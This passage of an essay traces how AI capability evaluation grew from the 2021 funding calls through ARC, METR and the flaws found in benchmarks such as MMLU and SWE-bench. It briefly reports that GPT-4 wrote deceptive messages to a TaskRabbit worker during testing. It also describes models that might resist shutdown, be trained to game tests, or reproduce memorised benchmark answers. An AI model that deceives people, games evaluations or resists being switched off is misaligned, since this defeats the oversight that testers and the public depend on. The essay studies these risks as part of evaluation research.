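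Open Philanthropy made the grants in April 2022, but the published totals differ. One version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives about $14.5 million, and another gives $15.7 million. A page of the same title (2022) from Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives $16.6 million. Grants added to the list later may explain the differences. All three totals cover the whole programme, not just measurement.

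Good Ventures names two recipients under measurement, David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, and six under interpretability. If McAllester and Wellman each stayed within the $1 million limit, they received at most $2 million together, or 12% to 14% of the total. This is well short of $10 million, though the lists may be incomplete and do not give the amount for each subject.

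Some measurement work was also listed under other headings. Open Philanthropy put Samuel Bowman under human feedback, although his laboratory was known for its datasets for evaluating language models. The lists don't show why measurement had so few recipients. Open Philanthropy may have received few applications, or many that it thought were weak. It had asked for measurement work on equal terms with interpretability, so the small number of grants is poor evidence that it looked down on measurement.

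Votes on a funding announcement are evidently a poor guide to how much people valued the work. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), the LessWrong version of the call, has a separate post for each subject. The post on measurement has 22 points from readers' votes and no comments, whereas the one on interpretability has 61 points and 13 comments, which suggests weak interest in measurement among researchers. But the post on human feedback also has 22 points and no comments, and human feedback was the main alignment programme at OpenAI.

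### The evaluation project at ARC

Barnes started her evaluation project at ARC in 2022. She reported to Christiano and took advice from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Her 2021 call had been mainly about alignment, but the new team began with dangerous capabilities and left alignment tests for later. The team wanted either to find clear obstacles that kept existing models from gaining power or to produce a frightening demonstration, such as a model tricking someone into revealing a password.

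The team broke each task into steps. At each step, a model suggested several actions, and a person or the model chose one. The model could also hand part of the task to another copy of itself. People working for the team added their own suggestions, rated the model's, and recorded which skill each step required.

Letting a person choose can make a large difference. If a model suggests a good action with probability p, and a person who always recognises good actions can choose from n independent suggestions at each of s steps, the chance of finishing the task is

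(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ˢ

Suppose a task has ten steps and each suggestion a model makes has a 50% chance of being right. With one suggestion at each step, the model finishes the task about once in a thousand attempts. With four suggestions at each step and a person choosing among them, it finishes about 52% of the time. Real suggestions are not independent and people make mistakes, but the comparison would help testers find out whether a model fails to produce good suggestions or produces them but fails to select them. A model of the second kind might need much less improvement to become dangerous.

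Unlike the 2021 calls, the project also linked test results to a decision. Barnes hoped that companies would use the results to make promises about training larger models. By the time Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023, Barnes's team had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, before their wider release, for the ability to spread and sustain themselves.

### Old and new ideas in 2023

Much of what Shevlane and colleagues proposed had already been published. Five of their nine dangerous capabilities closely resemble abilities in Steinhardt's call. Both include deception, long-term planning and hacking, which Shevlane and colleagues called cyber-offence. Steinhardt's "resource acquisition" became part of self-proliferation, in which a model earns money and rents computers to run copies of itself. The ability to model the training process became part of "situational awareness", which includes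 knowing whether one is in training, under test or in use. The other four capabilities were persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems. Of these, Cremer and Whittlestone had already discussed the manipulation of voters, and the Codex team had considered weapons.

Shevlane and colleagues' proposals for outside auditors, red teams and incident reports resemble those of Brundage and colleagues. Six people, including Clark, co-wrote both papers, and Whittlestone also co-wrote the 2023 one. Shevlane and colleagues cited Brundage's report and the paper on government monitoring, but not Barnes's call or Steinhardt's. They thanked Barnes for comments, and Christiano was a co-author, so Barnes's ideas could have reached them anyway.

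The main advance since 2021 was a detailed plan for using test results. Developers would test smaller models before a large training run and the large one at intervals during it. Worrying results would be a reason to delay or stop the run, change the training method, or train a weaker model. Further tests would inform decisions about release and security, and would continue after release because users find abilities that developers missed. ARC had already proposed tying further training to test results, and Shevlane and colleagues extended this to almost every stage of a model's development and use.

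Shevlane and colleagues also proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Under this rule, a company could not dismiss test results showing that a model can hack by pointing out that it usually behaves well. Before releasing the model, the company would need strong separate evidence of good behaviour and strong protection against misuse. Shevlane and colleagues expected the evidence of good behaviour to be the hardest to get, because a model might say it doesn't mind being switched off and still resist when it had a real chance to.

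The 2023 paper was also much more specific about how testing itself could do harm. A published set of hacking problems could help someone train a model to hack, and a company might rush if it heard that a rival's model had passed a test. Developers might also train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advised auditors to keep some tests secret. During its work on GPT-4, ARC had used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. These risks had become practical concerns because testers finally had models capable enough for them to matter.

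## Did the low status leave the field unprepared?

Few tests for dangerous capabilities were ready when politicians and companies began to want them in 2023 and 2024. Earlier neglect was probably part of the reason, because it left few people with experience of running such tests. Neglect is a much weaker explanation for the faults that people have since found in well-known tests, because many of those tests appeared after testing had gained money and attention.

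### The argument over SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required AI companies to run some evaluations, be open about them, and make safety cases (reasoned arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough). In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Barnes said that one objection that helped defeat the bill was that "these evals don't really exist, or people haven't done this before". Opponents also feared that modest rules would grow into heavy ones. Barnes thought a clear precedent would have weakened both objections. If a company had already made a safety case and reported the cost, opponents would have found it harder to claim that the cost might be enormous.

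Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made this argument in a letter to the bill's author on 7 August 2024. She called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill "significantly underdeveloped" and objected that companies would face liability under guidance that did not exist yet (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). House Science Committee Democrats repeated the point in another letter, to the speaker of California's Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and, in his veto message, asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

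But Lofgren might well have opposed the bill even if good evaluations had existed, because they would not have answered most of her other objections. She expected companies to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, and she feared that some companies would leave California. She also thought the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination.

Wiblin doubted Barnes's explanation too. He thought the final draft required only the bare minimum and failed because rich, well-connected companies campaigned against it. Barnes said that others might know the real reasons better, and then claimed only that good precedents make a bill harder to argue against. She also recalled an objection from late in the debate, that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A trusted test of dangerous capabilities might have given the bill a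 better one.

### How long early tests stayed useful

An earlier start would have helped in 2024 only if work from 2020 or 2021 had still been useful by then, and there are reasons to doubt that. Models at the time would have failed most tests for dangerous capabilities. Codex, for example, could not write good standalone malware in 2021. Outsiders also needed OpenAI's permission to test its largest models.

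An argument Barnes made in 2025 gives some support for waiting. She said that if safety research goes much better with the newest models, this year's work is worth little compared with what the same people could do with next year's models. She was arguing against joining an AI company just for access to its models, but the reasoning also applies to someone deciding in 2021 whether to build a test. She added that many people took up safety work only after ChatGPT or GPT-4 convinced them that the risk was real, so a project in 2021 would have had fewer people to hire.

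MMLU and TruthfulQA, two of the best-known tests by safety researchers from those years, suggest that early tests could stay useful for longer than this. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. By mid-2024 the best models from several companies were within a few points of each other, just below 90%. MMLU was therefore informative about the leading models for three or four years. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used both tests in a public ranking from 2023 until June 2024, when it switched to harder ones.

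Both had faults that took years to come out fully. Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. A model that always answered correctly might therefore score only about 93%, which left little room to distinguish between models that already scored almost 90%. In January 2025 Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without even seeing the questions, because the wording of the options gave the answers away. The makers of TruthfulQA then published a revised version. (The rules do not work on the main form of the test, in which models write their own answers.)

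These delays are some of the better evidence that low status did harm. Thousands of researchers relied on MMLU's scores, but the most thorough count of its errors came almost four years after its release, as one would expect if checking earned little credit.

Hendrycks and Woodside claimed in 2022 that datasets outlast methods. They pointed out that language researchers had abandoned nearly all their techniques from before BERT, a 2018 model. MMLU did outlast GPT-3, the most capable model in its first tests. But the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3, dates from 2017 and is still in use, so the claim is truer of particular models than of the ideas behind them. Hendrycks and Woodside did think there was a reasonable chance that nothing would replace deep learning.

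They also wrote that research communities survive changes of technique, and this point probably matters more here. A team that had tested models for dangerous capabilities in 2020 would have needed new tasks by 2023, but it would still have known how to recruit experts, spot a broken task and estimate the cost of a trial. This kind of experience goes out of date more slowly than a set of test questions, and the precedents that Barnes wanted for SB 1047 depended on it.

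A test can also stay useful for longer if it includes tasks far beyond what current models can do. METR, the organisation that grew out of Barnes's project at ARC, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The same kind of test produced both estimates, although the second is 1,440 times the first.

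A similar set of tasks built in 2021 could have stayed informative for about five years. But its makers would have had to pay experts to spend whole days on tasks that no existing model could begin, and to guess that language models would soon run programs and use other tools.

### Flaws in coding tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source programming projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and its fix is run against tests it has not seen. OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Few benchmarks before 2022 were checked as carefully.

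It was not enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so a good solution that used any other name would fail.
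- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could not solve any of these fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so models may have been close to that limit.

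Some models had also seen answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, could reproduce details of its description and solution.

Low status may explain part of this. Programmers had written most of the hidden tests to check their own solutions, so the tests often rejected other people's correct solutions. Reusing them saved a lot of work, the kind of shortcut Barnes had complained about in 2024. However, three engineers had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, so carelessness does not explain the remaining faults well. To catch every test that rejects a correct solution, a reviewer would have to imagine every correct solution. Such faults also matter more as models improve, because a model that solves few problems will usually fail the broken ones anyway.

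OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. OpenAI has some interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but others found similar problems. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit by an outsider, who checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor contacted the maintainers and got no reply. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

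### Models that outgrow their tests

METR's difficulties come mainly from the speed of progress. When METR released a larger set of tasks in January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". Only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

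When a test has too few hard tasks, its results become imprecise before they become useless. Lee points out that METR's range of plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not easily tell where its ability ended.

Adding longer tasks solves the problem only for a while. Suppose models can now do tasks that take a person h hours, the longest tasks in the test take L hours, and the time horizon doubles every d months. Models will reach the longest tasks in

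d × log₂(L / h)

months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a test with tasks of up to 16 hours lasts 16 months if models start at one hour. To make it last another year, METR would need tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR times most of its tasks by paying skilled people to complete them, so the cost would grow about as fast as the tasks.

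Each evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks, because METR tries each task six times, looks for cheating, and has several people review suspicious attempts. METR skips some models because it has limited capacity. A participant in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that most tasks longer than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so the original measure eventually won't be worth maintaining. Other ways of measuring ability might be cheaper, such as having AI systems estimate how hard a task is.

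METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed evaluations for METR's staff to judge. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, so METR cannot yet leave evaluation design, the hardest part of the work, to AI.

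Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring also leaves testers with tidier tasks than people do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR based its task times on a small, biased sample of people. Both problems could arise even in a field where testing had high status, because automatic scoring makes it practical to run hundreds of attempts and skilled people's time is expensive.

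Commercial pressure adds to these problems. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that companies often gave testers unstable access just before a release, and that staff who run tests inside a company are always rushing to avoid delaying the next model. She thought 1%, or a few percent, of the effort spent on improving a model would be enough for good evaluations. A company that refuses to spend that much may have little respect for testing, but a company that respects testing might still rush if its rivals were about to release something better.

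### How to separate the causes

Safety tests have attracted much more work since 2022, but flaws in them are still common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% covered only risks that people already understood well, and 79% relied on simple pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a good justification for how they did it.

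Pass rates can mislead because some dangerous requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in real conversations, so users would get harmful answers to them about six times as often as to requests about self-harm. A tester could make this correction in an afternoon if the data were available. Most tests omit it, so the omission is better evidence of poor habits than METR's shortage of 16-hour tasks is, though poor habits need not come from low status.

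A comparison between NeurIPS and NLP conferences could show how much status matters, because NLP already had a category for datasets when NeurIPS created its track. Auditors could draw random questions from tests published at both, before and after the track opened, and check the answers without knowing where each came from. If E is the share of questions with errors, the effect of the new track would be roughly

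(E for NeurIPS after − E for NeurIPS before) − (E for NLP after − E for NLP before)

For example, if the error rate fell from 12% to 8% at NeurIPS and from 9% to 8% in NLP, the track might account for 3 percentage points of the fall at NeurIPS. Faster progress and higher costs affected both groups, so much of their influence would cancel out. The auditors would need to compare tests of similar size and difficulty, and they might find few suitable tests from NeurIPS before 2021. They would also need to check whether the track raised the standing of careful work, because a track that rewarded careless datasets might leave the error rate unchanged. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

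Even a clear result would not settle whether better tests would have saved SB 1047. Laws on face recognition could help answer that question, because NIST had published large tests of the technology by 2019. If legislators debating those laws still complained that the science was immature, the same complaint about SB 1047 probably had less to do with missing tests than Barnes thought.

### Changes in status since 2022

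Capability measurement has clearly gained standing. The NeurIPS track now has evaluations first in its name, and Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* begins with evaluating capabilities, a subject missing from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 categories. Anthropic does not say that the order reflects importance, but a leading alignment team evidently considers measurement part of its field.

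METR's graph of time horizons has also become famous outside the field. Witkin, one of its harshest critics, writes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it constantly. He also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calls METR's test the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But METR's test, like ImageNet, may be an exception.

The work still had trouble attracting people in 2025. Barnes, who was recruiting for METR at the time, said that people irrationally underinvest in gathering data and building good evaluations because the work is slightly annoying and unglamorous. She thought interpretability was somewhat overrated by comparison, given how much investment it already received. METR found it harder to hire technical staff than to raise money, and she complained that it could not find a single senior software engineer. She put much of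 the difficulty down to pay. METR roughly matched the salaries at AI companies but could not offer shares in a company whose value might rise sharply.
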